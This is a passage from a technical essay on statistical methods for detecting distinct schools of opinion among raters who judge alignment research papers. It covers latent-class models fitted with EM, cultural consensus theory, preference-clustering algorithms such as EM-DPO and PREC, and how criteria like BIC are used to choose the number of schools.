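- raters' weights are independent of the features of the options they see
- the distribution of weights meets Carleman's condition, which rules out extremely heavy tails (normal, uniform and exponential distributions all satisfy it).

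A developer could easily break the independence condition by sending interpretability papers to interpretability researchers, so assigning papers at random is safer. The assumption of known features is harder to meet, because researchers have not agreed on which features matter in an alignment paper. Even when all the conditions hold, learning the distribution may take a lot of data. *Semiparametric Identification and Fisher Information* (2016) proves that, for continuously varying weights, the quantiles of the distribution are only "irregularly" identified, meaning estimates improve more slowly than usual as the sample grows.

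Two-way comparisons are sometimes enough. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues proved in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) that with exactly two types of rater and at least five items, anonymous two-way comparisons almost always determine both types' preferences. The exceptions have measure zero, so preferences picked at random would almost never be among them. Exactly opposed types are one exception. Real schools are unlikely to be exact opposites. But the proof assumes unlimited data, and nearly opposite schools would be hard to identify from a realistic number of votes.

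### Many comparisons from each rater

The problem with two-way comparisons is much less serious if each rater makes many of them under the same identifier. A rater who picks the experimental paper 90% of the time will give matching answers in two similar comparisons 82% of the time, while an indifferent rater will do so half the time. The analyst can therefore tell opposed schools from indifferent raters.

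Chidambaram and colleagues show that an analyst can work out one person's weights from two-way comparisons if there are at least as many sufficiently different comparisons as features. They consider this impractical for realistic reward models, which have so many features. But finding schools doesn't require estimating every person's weights precisely, because members of a school provide evidence about each other. Zhang and colleagues review methods that recover hidden types from small sets of comparisons by the same type of rater, in one case as few as three. Three-way comparisons are therefore useful for an alignment panel, but not essential if each member judges dozens of papers.

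Linking each rater's answers also helps in learning the reward. Suppose seven raters score an experiment two points above a theoretical paper and five score it four points below. On average the experiment is half a point worse, yet it wins 52% of single comparisons, because a vote doesn't record how strongly the rater feels. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that no method can learn the average reward across types of rater from anonymous comparisons. Knowing only which pairs of answers came from the same person allows a partial correction.

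One way to rank options correctly by average reward is to have people repeat the same comparison. Aiyer and Shao prove that the number of repeats needed grows with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap between two options' average rewards. Halving the gap therefore adds a roughly constant number of repeats. If each person's preference is instead estimated separately and the results averaged, which is a more obvious method, halving the gap at least quadruples the number. Aiyer and Shao make no assumptions about how preferences are related across people or tasks, but they do assume, as Saravanan and colleagues do, that repeats are independent.

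Some mixtures are hard to recover even from suitable data. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports simulations that tested whether its model could recover known types. It usually did, but it failed when there were many types with similar scores or when noise dominated. Alignment schools may well agree about most papers, in which case an analyst could find two or three schools more easily than seven or eight.

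### Tests on simulated raters

Chidambaram and colleagues also built EM-DPO, an algorithm that looks for hidden types and trains a separate language model for each. It combines expectation-maximisation, an iterative method for fitting mixture models, with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on people's choices without a separate reward model. The algorithm estimates the probability that each person belongs to each type, retrains each type's model on people's choices weighted by those probabilities, and repeats.

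The first test used simulated people, each with one of three personalities, two of which were exact opposites. Each person made one choice between phrases such as "act wild and crazy". The table gives the accuracy of the best model for each personality.

| Training method | First opposed personality | Second opposed personality | Third personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models, true personalities known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |
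| EM-DPO, three-way choices | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| EM-DPO, two-way choices | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| One model for everyone | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |

Three-way choices helped with the opposed personalities, as the theory predicts, but accuracy remained far below what was possible when the personalities were known. For the third personality, a single model did better than either version of EM-DPO. The comparison also doesn't isolate the theoretical advantage of three-way choices, because picking a favourite from three phrases gives more information than picking one from two.

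The second test used national opinion polls to simulate people from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan. The 1,500 simulated people in the training data each answered 32 questions, and the algorithm used choices between two answers. Compared with a single model, EM-DPO raised accuracy from 68.1% to 71.0% for Britain and from 75.4% to 76.7% for Pakistan, but lowered it slightly for Indonesia and Mexico. It improved reward margins, which measure how strongly a model favours the chosen answer, for all four countries.

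Chidambaram and colleagues then merged the models into one, trying to minimise the largest loss any group would have relative to its own model. On the opinion data, this largest loss was 1.73, compared with 3.18 for ordinary training on everyone's choices. On the personality data, it was 3.44, compared with 4.14.

These results are weak evidence that the algorithm would find schools among alignment raters. All the people were simulated. The researchers also scored each group using whichever model suited it best, and this doesn't test whether the algorithm put individuals in the right group. They chose four groups for both datasets, although the personality data contained only three.

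### A checklist for collecting ratings

Besides a common core and random assignment, a developer who may later want to infer schools should plan for:

- Rater identifiers. A pseudonym is enough, as long as each person keeps the same one throughout.
- Repeats. Each rater should judge a few core papers again after several weeks, without seeing their earlier scores.
- Abstention. The form should offer "equally good" and "cannot compare" as separate answers.
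- Rankings. Reading the papers takes most of the time, so a rater who has read 10 of them may as well rank them all. The ranking implies 45 two-way comparisons, although these are not independent of each other. Like any comparison, it also removes differences in severity.
- Papers with author and institution hidden. The developer should remove the names of the lab and the AI system, along with clues such as acknowledgements and the names of internal tools. Otherwise, raters who favour one lab's papers could look like a school. Raters can guess each paper's origin after scoring it, which lets the developer check whether the concealment worked.

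## Fitting a model that infers schools from ratings

When many raters have voted on the same papers, an analyst can use a latent-class model to look for schools among them. In this model, each rater belongs to one unrecorded school, and each school has its own probability of approving each paper. The analyst fits the model by searching for the school sizes and approval probabilities that make the recorded votes most probable.

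### The latent-class model

Gollini and Murphy (2013), in *Mixture of Latent Trait Analyzers for Model-Based Clustering of Categorical Data*, give the formula for yes-or-no answers. Rewritten for raters and papers, it has two parts:

*L*ᵢₖ = Πⱼ πₖⱼ^(*x*ᵢⱼ) × (1 − πₖⱼ)^(1 − *x*ᵢⱼ)

log-likelihood = Σᵢ log(Σₖ ηₖ *L*ᵢₖ)

- *x*ᵢⱼ is 1 if rater *i* approved paper *j* and 0 if they rejected it.
- πₖⱼ is the probability that a member of school *k* approves paper *j*.
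- *L*ᵢₖ is the probability of all of rater *i*'s votes if the rater belongs to school *k*. The symbol Πⱼ means multiplying over papers.
- ηₖ is the share of raters who belong to school *k*. The shares add up to 1.
- Σₖ adds over schools and Σᵢ adds over raters.

Because any number raised to the power 0 is 1, the exponents leave a factor of πₖⱼ for an approval and 1 − πₖⱼ for a rejection. If a rater never saw a paper, the analyst omits that paper's factor.

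Multiplying the factors assumes that a rater's school explains every connection between their votes. Among raters with standard X, for example, those who approve paper P must be no more likely than the others to approve paper Q. This assumption, called local independence, often fails.

### Fitting the model with the EM algorithm

If the analyst knew which school each rater belonged to, estimating the approval rates would be a matter of counting. If the analyst knew the approval rates, Bayes' theorem would give the probability that a rater belongs to each school. The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm starts from a guess at the rates and shares, then alternates between these two calculations:

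- **E-step.** Calculate each rater's membership probabilities from the current rates and shares: *w*ᵢₖ = ηₖ*L*ᵢₖ / (the sum of η*L* over all schools).
- **M-step.** Recalculate the rates and shares, counting each rater as a fractional member of every school. The new share ηₖ is the average of *w*ᵢₖ over raters. The new rate πₖⱼ is the total *w*ᵢₖ of the raters who approved paper *j*, divided by the total *w*ᵢₖ of all raters who voted on it.

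Each round raises the likelihood or leaves it unchanged, and the analyst stops when it barely moves.

The example panel's true values can serve as the starting guess for one round. The shares are 7/12 for X and 5/12 for Y, and the approval rates for papers P, Q and R are 0.9, 0.3 and 0.42 for X, and 0.2, 0.9 and 0.42 for Y. Suppose three raters have voted so far, and none of them approved R. The E-step gives:

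| Votes | Probability if X | Probability if Y | Membership probability for X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves only P | 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.58 = 0.365 | 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.58 = 0.012 | 0.98 |
| Approves only Q | 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.58 = 0.017 | 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.58 = 0.418 | 0.06 |
| Approves P and Q | 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.58 = 0.157 | 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.58 = 0.104 | 0.68 |

For the third rater, the last column is (7 × 0.157) / (7 × 0.157 + 5 × 0.104). The factor for R is 0.58 in both schools, so it cancels.

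In the M-step, the three raters together count as 0.978 + 0.055 + 0.677 = 1.71 members of X. The first and third approved P, so X's new approval rate for P is (0.978 + 0.677) / 1.71, or about 0.97. The second and third approved Q, so its new rate for Q is (0.055 + 0.677) / 1.71, or about 0.43. Y's rates become 0.27 for P and 0.98 for Q, and X's share falls slightly, from 58% to 57%.

The probability of the three raters' votes rises from 0.0054 to 0.035. No model could exceed 1/27, or 0.037, because the probabilities of three different voting patterns can't add up to more than 1. But this near-perfect fit is a sign of too little data. Most of the improvement comes from paper R, which none of the three raters approved. Its approval rate drops from 0.42 to zero in both schools, so approval of R is now impossible under the model. Bayesian versions of the model avoid rates of zero by, in effect,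 adding imaginary votes. With one imaginary approval and one imaginary rejection, X's rate for R would be 1 / 3.71, or 0.27.

Even unlimited raters would not be enough if they voted only on these three papers. Since R doesn't distinguish the schools, the only useful evidence is how often each of the four combinations of votes on P and Q occurs. These frequencies add up to 1, so only three are independent, but the analyst needs to estimate five numbers: two approval rates for each school and the share of raters in X. Adding a third contested paper would bring both counts to seven, and three contested papers is the minimum for two schools.

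If both schools start with identical rates, every rater's membership probabilities equal the shares, and EM never separates the schools. Gollini and Murphy warn that different starting values can give different results, because EM may stop at a solution that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall. Analysts therefore run EM from many random starts and keep the solution with the highest likelihood. The numbering of the schools is arbitrary, so X may be school 1 in one run and school 2 in the next.

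### When severity looks like a school

A latent-class model can easily put raters who share one standard into different classes because some are harsher than others. For example, 12 raters might all share one standard, but six might be lenient and six harsh, with a constant gap between the groups of two points in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of approval).

| | Lenient raters approve | Harsh raters approve |
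|---|---|---|
| Strong paper | 95% | 72% |
| Average paper | 80% | 35% |
| Weak paper | 50% | 12% |

Both groups rank the papers in the same order, so they belong to one school. But their approval rates differ, and a latent-class model can only represent this by putting them in separate classes. If a rater approves eight out of ten average papers, the model gives a 99% probability that they belong to the lenient class. A developer who gave the two classes equal weight would be balancing harsh raters against lenient ones, even though both share the same view of good research.

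The estimated approval rates can reveal the mistake. If one class approves more of everything, the classes probably differ in severity. In the example panel, by contrast, X approves more experiments and Y approves more theoretical arguments. Real data can contain both patterns. Severity also usually varies by degree, so a model may split a continuous range of severity into several classes. Gollini and Murphy warn that a latent-class model will produce too many groups when local independence fails.

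They solve this by adding a continuous trait to each class. A simple version for raters is

P(rater *i* in school *k* approves paper *j*) = σ(*c*ₖⱼ + *v* × *y*ᵢ)

where *c*ₖⱼ measures how much paper *j* appeals to school *k*, *y*ᵢ is the rater's leniency, and *v* is how much leniency varies. The model assumes that leniency follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A lenient rater is now more likely to approve every paper, whichever school they belong to, so the model no longer needs a separate class for lenient raters.

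In Gollini and Murphy's general model, *v* can differ between papers and between groups, so the trait can capture more than leniency. If *v* were positive for experiments and negative for theoretical arguments, the trait would become a scale from theory-minded to experiment-minded. It could then account for much of the difference between X and Y and hide real schools. An analyst who wants to remove only differences in leniency should use the same *v* for every paper.

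Gollini and Murphy tested their model on votes in the US Congress and on a survey of long-term care. It fitted both datasets much better than models with only classes or only a trait. This suggests that legislators within a voting bloc still differ by degree, and alignment raters within a school may well do the same.

### One truth or several answer keys

A latent-class model assigns the hidden category to the rater, whereas an influential model published by the statisticians Dawid and Skene in 1979 assigns it to the item. They were interested in medical records, where clinicians may record different answers to the same question about a patient. Their model assumes that each patient has one true answer and that each clinician has their own error rates, meaning the probabilities of recording each answer when a given answer is true. EM again fits the model, alternating between estimating the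 true answers and estimating the error rates.

This works well when there is a fact to get right, but it treats all disagreement as error. Suppose the example panel rates many papers, half like P and half like Q. On average, 61% of the panel approves a paper like P and 55% approves one like Q. If the algorithm starts from these proportions, it will tend to label the experiments good and the theoretical arguments bad. Raters with standard X then look fairly accurate, since they approve 90% of the "good" papers and 30% of the "bad" ones. Raters with standard Y approve 20% of the "good" papers and 90% of the "bad" ones, so each approval from a Y rater would divide the model's odds that a paper is good by 4.5.

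*Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (Gürkan and Suchow, 2023) compares cultural consensus theory, which dates from the mid-1980s, to working out the answer key for a test while grading the people who took it. People whose answers are close to the group's consensus get a high competence score, and their answers then count for more in estimating the consensus. Early versions of the theory assumed one answer key for everybody, but later versions give each group, or "culture", its own.

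Anders, Oravecz and Batchelder (2014), in *Cultural consensus theory for continuous responses*, built a multi-culture version for scores on a continuous scale. They convert each score to log-odds, so that it can take any value, and model the result as

*s*ᵢⱼ = *a*ᵢ × (*t*ₖⱼ + *e*ᵢⱼ) + *b*ᵢ

Here *t*ₖⱼ is culture *k*'s answer key for item *j*, and *e*ᵢⱼ is random error, which is smaller for more competent people and larger for more difficult items. The multiplier *a*ᵢ is above 1 for people who prefer the ends of the scale and below 1 for people who stay near the middle. The term *b*ᵢ represents severity by shifting all of a person's scores up or down.

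The model implies a simple rule for how strongly two people's scores correlate across items:

correlation between two people = (first person's correlation with their own key) × (second person's correlation with their own key) × (correlation between the two keys)

Two people who each correlate 0.8 with the same key should correlate 0.64 with each other. If they use different keys that correlate 0.5, the figure falls to 0.32. Neither *a* nor *b* affects these figures, because stretching or shifting someone's scores doesn't change correlations. A single weak correlation is ambiguous, because two members of the same school who each correlate 0.57 with its key would also correlate 0.32 with each other. To tell carelessness from a different standard, an analyst has to check whether each person agrees with somebody else.

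Anders and colleagues applied the model to a survey in which 66 people rated the importance of 30 habits for healthy living from 0 to 100%. They settled on three cultures, though the choice between two and three was close.

| Culture | Members | Distinctive beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 | Most habits less important, especially avoiding genetically modified food and "detoxifying" the body |
| 2 | 14 | Avoiding genetically modified food very important; less favourable to animal products |
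| 3 | 13 | Avoiding genetically modified food very important; more favourable to animal products |

The three answer keys correlated with each other at 0.56 to 0.68, so the cultures agreed on a good deal. The model inferred the cultures from the ratings alone, without respondents' ages or countries.

Severity may still account for part of the split. To make the estimates unique, the model sets the average shift within each culture to zero, so if all the members of a group are harsh, their harshness appears in the group's answer key. This could partly explain culture 1's generally low ratings. Severity can't explain the whole split, because keys that differed only by a constant would correlate perfectly. For an alignment panel, a correlation near 1 between two schools' keys would suggest that the schools differ mainly in severity.

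The model may work with small panels. In simulations with 20 people in each of three cultures and 30 items, it put everyone in the right group. Anders and colleagues report that it can also recover cultures with as few as six members if there are 30 items, or with 25 members and nine items. But the model itself generated these data, using unrelated answer keys. Alignment schools whose keys overlap as much as those in the health survey would be harder to separate.

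In this theory, competence means agreement with one's group, not being right. An alignment rater who correctly spots a flaw that the rest of their school misses would get a lower competence estimate, and their future scores would count for less.

An answer key also covers only the items that people have rated, but a training reward has to score papers that nobody has seen. Gürkan and Suchow replace the key with a formula. A pretrained neural network turns each item into a list of numbers called an embedding, and each culture has its own weights for these numbers. The weighted sum is the culture's predicted answer, even for a new item, so the formula is in effect that culture's reward model. On judgements of risks, food, leaders, faces and humour, this version predicted the degree of consensus better than the standard theory and generalised well to new items.

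### Learning schools and reward models together

If raters compare papers instead of voting on them one by one, an analyst can combine the latent-class idea with the Bradley-Terry-Luce model. Each school *k* has its own reward *r*ₖ, and

P(a member of school *k* prefers paper A to paper B) = σ(*r*ₖ(A) − *r*ₖ(B))

The rest of the likelihood is unchanged. For each school, the analyst multiplies these probabilities over a rater's comparisons, then averages the products over schools, weighted by the schools' shares.

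Suppose X gives every experiment a reward two points higher than every theoretical argument, and Y does the reverse. A member of X then picks the experiment 88% of the time, and a member of Y picks it 12% of the time. Each choice of an experiment therefore multiplies the odds that a rater belongs to X by 7.4, and each choice of a theoretical argument divides them by 7.4. With the usual starting odds of 7 to 5, a rater who picks the experiment in three of four comparisons has about a 99% probability of belonging to X.

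Using comparisons removes differences in raters' severity but not in their consistency. Two raters may rank papers in the same order even though one wavers more. In a Bradley-Terry-Luce model, the wavering rater appears to have rewards that are closer together, so a mixture can split one school into decisive and hesitant members. An analyst can check for this by seeing whether two inferred schools rank the papers in the same order.

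For long texts such as papers, *r*ₖ is usually a neural network, and the M-step becomes a round of training. Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, describe an algorithm that learns the groups and the reward models together by assigning each annotator to the model that best predicts their choices. They trained a small language model on 21 annotators' choices between summaries of Reddit posts. The model also learned 16 numbers describing each annotator, which they used to divide the annotators into two groups. They then trained a reward model for each group.

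The pooled model picked the preferred summary in 52.1% of test pairs, and the two group models in 53.2% and 52.7%. Guessing would score 50%, so all three models had learned very little. Shashidhar and colleagues don't report the pooled model's accuracy for each group separately, so one group's choices may just have been easier to predict. These results are very weak evidence for clustering, although a stronger base model might have done better.

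### PREC and "leaky" assignment

A more thorough test of joint learning comes from robotics. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, wanted to serve many users with a few versions of a robot's behaviour, since testing a separate version for each person would be expensive. Their system, PREC (Preference-based Reward Clustering), uses "good" or "bad" labels for short clips of movement, not comparisons between clips. It works in four steps:

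1. An encoder learns to represent movements by predicting how the robot's state will change. It uses clips from all users but ignores their labels, so mistaken labels can't distort it.
2. Each of *K* groups gets a small neural network that turns the encoder's output into a reward. The developer chooses *K*.
3. A modified EM algorithm alternates between assigning users to groups and retraining each group's network.
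4. The developer trains one version of the robot's behaviour on each group's reward.

PREC's "leaky" EM modifies the M-step by giving each user full weight in their most probable group and a weight of 0.05 in every other group. Ordinary EM counts a user as a fractional member of every group, which can blur the groups together. "Hard" EM counts each user only in their most probable group, so a group that briefly shrinks to one or two users may overfit to them.

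Of the three raters in the worked round, hard and leaky EM both assign the first and third to X and the second to Y.

| Approval rate after one round | Ordinary EM | Hard EM | Leaky EM |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, paper P | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| X, paper Q | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Y, paper P | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Y, paper Q | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

Hard EM estimates Y's rates from one person's votes, so Y's estimated rate of approving P is zero. The leak keeps that rate above zero, but it doesn't reflect the evidence about each rater. The first and third raters get the same weights, although the first almost certainly belongs to X and the third could easily belong to Y.

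Kim and colleagues prove that if the groups' shares stay fixed, a round of leaky EM never decreases a certain lower bound on the log-likelihood. The E-step chooses the assignments that maximise this bound, and the M-step improves the reward networks while holding the assignments fixed. Since the bound can't exceed zero, it must converge. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the algorithm finds the right groups, or even the best value of the bound.

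The test of PREC used four simulated walking or running robots and 30 simulated users. Each user had their own weights for three qualities, such as stability and energy efficiency, and labelled 50 clips, marking a clip "good" if its weighted score exceeded 0.5. The table shows the silhouette score, averaged over the four robots. This score compares how close each user's true weights are to those of their own group and to those of the nearest other group. It ranges from −1 to 1, and higher is better.

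| Method | 2 groups | 3 groups | 5 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random groups | 0.03 | −0.08 | −0.22 |
| Train a network for each user, then group the users | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Estimate each user's weights on the true qualities, then group the users | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| PREC | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.54 |

PREC's advantage was small for two groups and large for five. Unlike PREC, the third method was given the qualities that mattered, but it estimated each user's weights from only 50 labels before forming any groups. PREC pooled the labels of similar users while still estimating which users were similar. An alignment panel would probably have even fewer ratings per person, so learning the groups and the rewards together looks like the better approach there too.

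With three or five groups, PREC also produced robot behaviour that users liked more on average than behaviour from a single pooled model or from a separate model for each user. The advantage held for the least satisfied 30% of users and largely persisted when Kim and colleagues altered 16% or 28% of the labels. The leak's own effect is less clear. When PREC used its pretrained encoder, adding the leak raised average satisfaction for all four robots, for example from 0.551 to 0.577 for the Walker2d robot. Without the encoder, the leak made little difference for two robots, raised satisfaction for Walker2d, and lowered it from 0.680 to 0.643 for Hopper.

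PREC needs less overlap in what people rate than a latent-class model, which has to estimate a separate approval rate for every paper. The users labelled different clips, and PREC's reward networks can detect that two users like the same kind of movement even if they never saw the same clip. For research papers, this would require an encoder that captures what raters care about, such as whether an argument would still hold for a more capable model. If the encoder captured only topic and writing style, the system would group raters by those.

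The simulation also gave every user the same threshold of 0.5, so it didn't test whether PREC can separate strict users from users with different preferences. Single labels, unlike comparisons, don't cancel out a rater's severity, so an analyst working with real raters would need to add a severity term or collect comparisons instead.

### Using affiliation as a starting point

The models so far ignore declared affiliations, but an analyst can use an affiliation without letting it decide a rater's school. In an ordinary latent-class model, every rater starts with the same probability of belonging to school *k*, namely ηₖ. An analyst can let this starting probability, or prior, depend on the rater's employer and leave the rest of the model alone. For the example panel, the formula is

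log(prior probability of X / prior probability of Y) = γ₀ + γ₁*z*ᵢ

where *z*ᵢ is 1 for raters at Lab A and 0 for raters at Institute B. Five of the six raters at Lab A have standard X, compared with two of the six at Institute B, so γ₀ is log(2/4) = −0.69 and γ₁ is 2.30. The votes then update the prior as before:

| Votes | Membership probability for X, employer ignored | At Lab A | At Institute B |
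|---|---|---|---|
| Approves only P | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Approves P and Q | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.43 |
| Approves only Q | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.02 |

The employer matters most when the votes are ambiguous. A rater at Lab A who approves only Q still probably belongs to Y. With more votes, the employer hardly matters.

*Flexible Bayesian modelling of concomitant covariate effects in mixture models* (Berrettini, Galimberti and colleagues, 2021) applies this type of model to Brexit votes in the British House of Commons. A later version appeared in a statistics journal as *Identifying Brexit voting patterns in the British house of commons* (2024). The 2021 version covers 638 members of Parliament (MPs) and 16 votes held between 25 March and 1 April 2019, with each MP recorded as "aye", "no" or "absent" on each vote. An MP's prior depended on their age, the share of Leave voters in their constituency,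 and how many parties effectively competed for the seat. The priors followed smooth curves instead of straight lines, so the model could capture a characteristic that mattered only above a certain level.

Berrettini and colleagues fitted their model without party membership, then compared the resulting groups with the parties. The best-fitting model had 11 groups, which matched party membership with an adjusted Rand index of 0.458, where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means no better than chance. The largest group had 217 MPs, 211 of them Conservatives, and supported leaving the European Union even without a deal. Labour MPs fell mainly into two groups of 108 and 101. Both groups favoured close ties with the EU, but they differed most over whether to cancel Brexit to avoid leaving without a deal. A third group consisted of 19 Labour MPs, mostly from Leave-voting constituencies, who often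 departed from the party line. Another group combined 47 MPs from the Scottish National Party, Plaid Cymru and the Liberal Democrats with seven others.

Party labels would therefore have missed the divisions within Labour and the similarity between three smaller parties. Employers probably put less pressure on alignment raters to agree than parties put on their members to vote together, so employer labels may fit inferred schools even less well. But legislators voting on a single national dispute are only loosely comparable to researchers judging papers.

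A model can also mistake a role for an opinion. One of the groups included the whole Cabinet, and the group's members were absent from most of the votes. Ministers take positions jointly, so their absences probably reflect their office more than their individual views. A model could make the same mistake on an alignment panel if it treats "cannot compare" as an answer and everyone at one company avoids judging a competitor's work.

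In simulations, using the raters' characteristics improved the inferred groups only modestly, and using them with a poorly chosen formula made the results worse. With two true groups and five questions, the adjusted Rand index was 0.834 when the model fitted smooth curves to the characteristics and 0.794 when it ignored them. With six groups and 12 questions, the figures were 0.781 and 0.776. In the two-group simulation, a model with straight lines in place of the true curves chose the right number of groups in only 26 of 100 datasets, compared with 99 for the model that ignored the characteristics. The choice between curves and straight lines doesn't apply to employers, which are categories, but a long list of small employers would require many coefficients, with few raters to estimate each one.

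Including affiliation also prevents the analyst from using it as an independent check, the way Berrettini and colleagues used party. It can put two raters with identical votes in different schools, as would happen to a rater at Lab A and one at Institute B who both approve P and Q but not R. Using affiliation only for new raters would limit both problems.

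## Deciding how many schools there are, or whether there are any

A latent-class model fitted with the EM algorithm divides raters into as many schools as the analyst specifies, even when the panel has none. The analyst therefore has to fit models with one, two, three or more classes and choose between them. They can't choose by likelihood alone, because adding a class never lowers the maximum likelihood. If every rater had their own class, the model could reproduce every vote exactly.

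### The usual criteria

The most common criterion is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which charges a model for each parameter:

BIC = −2 × log-likelihood + *p* × ln(*n*)

Here *p* is the number of parameters and *n* is the number of raters. The analyst picks the model with the lowest BIC, so an extra parameter has to raise the log-likelihood by ½ ln(*n*), which is 1.6 for 24 raters. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) replaces ln(*n*) with 2, so each parameter has to raise the log-likelihood by only 1. *Class Enumeration and Parameter Recovery of Growth Mixture Modeling* cites evidence that AIC did better than BIC when samples were small and classes poorly separated, but tended to find too many classes in other cases.

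The bootstrapped likelihood-ratio test compares a model that has *K* classes with one that has *K* + 1:

1. Fit both models to the real votes and record how much the log-likelihood rises.
2. Simulate a few hundred panels of the same size from the fitted *K*-class model.
3. Fit both models to each simulated panel. The rises show how much an unnecessary class improves the fit by chance.
4. Reject *K* classes if the real rise is larger than, say, 95% of the simulated ones.

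Analysts use simulation to compare models with different numbers of classes because the standard chi-squared tables don't apply. An empty class could have any approval rates without changing the model's fit, which violates an assumption behind the tables.

Nylund, Asparouhov and Muthén (2007), in *Deciding on the Number of Classes in Latent Class Analysis*, compared these methods on simulated samples, the smallest of which had 200 people. BIC did best among the information criteria, and the bootstrapped test identified the number of classes very consistently.

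A third approach is to hide some of each rater's votes, fit the models to the rest, and see which model best predicts the hidden votes. In the example panel, a one-school model given the overall approval rates would correctly predict 61% of votes on papers like P and 55% on papers like Q. A model also given each rater's school would correctly predict 86% and 78%. Unnecessary schools tend to make these predictions worse, so the method needs no separate penalty for adding schools. The analyst should hide individual votes instead of whole raters, because the model can't assign a rater to a school if all of that rater's votes are hidden.

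### Why small panels strain these criteria

With 60 papers, a latent-class model needs 60 parameters for one school, 121 for two (120 approval rates and one share) and 182 for three. If 24 raters vote on every paper, they cast 1,440 votes, or about 12 per parameter in the two-school model. An approval rate estimated from 12 votes has a standard error of up to 14 percentage points.

The second school adds 61 parameters, so it has to raise the log-likelihood by about 97 to lower BIC. Whether it does depends on how sharply the schools disagree.

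| Two schools on a panel of 24 | Average rise in log-likelihood | Rise that BIC requires |
|---|---|---|
| X and Y, voting on 20 papers each like P, Q and R | 208 | 97 |
| One school approves 60% of 30 experiments and 40% of 30 theoretical arguments; the other does the reverse | 16 | 97 |

An analyst would probably detect X and Y but miss the milder split. The rises in the table leave out the extra fit that a larger model gets by chance, but including it wouldn't make the milder split detectable. Detecting that split with BIC would take roughly 200 raters or more. The result for X and Y isn't completely secure either, because it depends on the choice of *n*. Latent-class analysts normally count people, but if they counted votes, the required rise would be 222 and the panel would be borderline.

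Mild splits are similarly hard to detect with held-out prediction. Hiding a fifth of the votes gives 288 to predict, so the measured accuracy has a standard error of about three percentage points. The milder split might improve accuracy by only a few points.

A second school is much easier to detect when it adds fewer parameters. Suppose the analyst first labels each paper as an experiment or a theoretical argument, and lets the schools differ only in how much they favour each kind. The second school then adds three parameters instead of 61, and the required rise drops from 97 to 4.8, which the milder split would usually pass. However, the analyst has to guess beforehand what the schools disagree about, and will miss any disagreement that doesn't follow the labels.

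Wurpts and Geiser (2014), in *Is adding more indicators to a latent class analysis beneficial or detrimental?*, tested how small a sample can be. They simulated two or three classes answering four to 12 yes-or-no questions, with 1,000 datasets for each combination of conditions. With samples of 70 people, the algorithm often failed to finish or produced classes that nobody could match to the true ones, even though they gave it the correct number of classes and started it from the true values. They therefore judged samples of that size infeasible under virtually any condition.

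A panel of 24 is far below that limit, but 60 papers are far more than 12 questions. Wurpts and Geiser found that more questions, and questions on which the classes differ sharply, could partly make up for a small sample. A characteristic that strongly predicts class membership, as an employer might, could do the same. Their results therefore leave open whether a small panel that votes on many contested papers would work.

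Different criteria can also support different numbers of classes. *Digital-Use/Efficiency Phenotypes Versus Professional Role in Explaining Perceived Digital Benefit*, a survey of people working in anaesthesia and intensive care, fitted one to five classes to 12 yes-or-no items. BIC was best with two classes, while a version of BIC adjusted for sample size kept improving through four, as did entropy, a measure of how clearly people fall into one class. The researchers chose three as a compromise, since the smallest class in the four-class model had only 14 people. They said this choice didn't identify a uniquely true number of classes, and repeated their main comparison with two and four. Alignment researchers could also repeat their comparisons with other values of *K*, so that no conclusion depends on a single choice.

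### How a smooth range of opinion turns into false schools

Even when all the criteria select two classes, there may be no schools, because opinions that vary smoothly from one rater to the next can produce false classes, just as differences in severity can.

The psychologists Daniel Bauer and Patrick Curran demonstrated a version of the problem in 2003, using growth mixture models, which sort people by how they change over time. They simulated a single population whose measurements didn't follow a normal distribution, and the usual criteria favoured two classes. The second class only helped the model fit the shape of the distribution.

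A few classes can approximate a continuous distribution (Sterba, Baldasaro and Bauer, 2012), much as the bars of a histogram approximate a curve. Researchers nevertheless often want to interpret the classes as real subpopulations.

The same thing can happen on a panel of raters. Suppose 24 raters vote on 30 experiments and 30 theoretical arguments. A vote is "pro-experiment" if it approves an experiment or rejects a theoretical argument. The raters' shares of pro-experiment votes are spread evenly from 10% to 90%.

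A second class raises the log-likelihood by about 109 on average, more than the 97 needed to improve BIC. The analyst would probably report two schools, one voting pro-experiment 70% of the time and the other 30%. With several hundred raters spread over the same range, three schools would start to have the best BIC. The number of schools reported would therefore depend on the size of the panel, even when the range of opinion stayed the same.

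The analyst can catch this mistake by checking how much members' votes vary within each inferred school. In a real school with a 70% rate, members would average 42 pro-experiment votes out of 60, with a standard deviation of about 3.5 from random error. On the smooth panel, raters assigned to this school would also average about 42, but the standard deviation would be about 7, and some raters would be very close to the boundary with the other school. Severity barely affects this check, because a harsh rater approves fewer experiments but also rejects more theoretical arguments.

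### Economists: no camps, but one axis

Two studies of the same panel of leading economists show how easily researchers can disagree about whether a profession has schools. Since 2011, the University of Chicago's business school has regularly asked the panellists, who come from seven top American departments, whether they agree with statements about policy. Economists traditionally call the more free-market departments, such as Chicago, "freshwater", and the more interventionist ones on the coasts, such as Harvard and MIT, "saltwater".

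Gordon and Dahl (2013), in *Views among Economists*, analysed 41 panellists' answers to 80 questions and found broad agreement. Only 6% of answers opposed the consensus, and on 32 questions nobody opposed it. How often panellists joined the consensus varied more than chance would explain, but this doesn't show that any of them dissented together.

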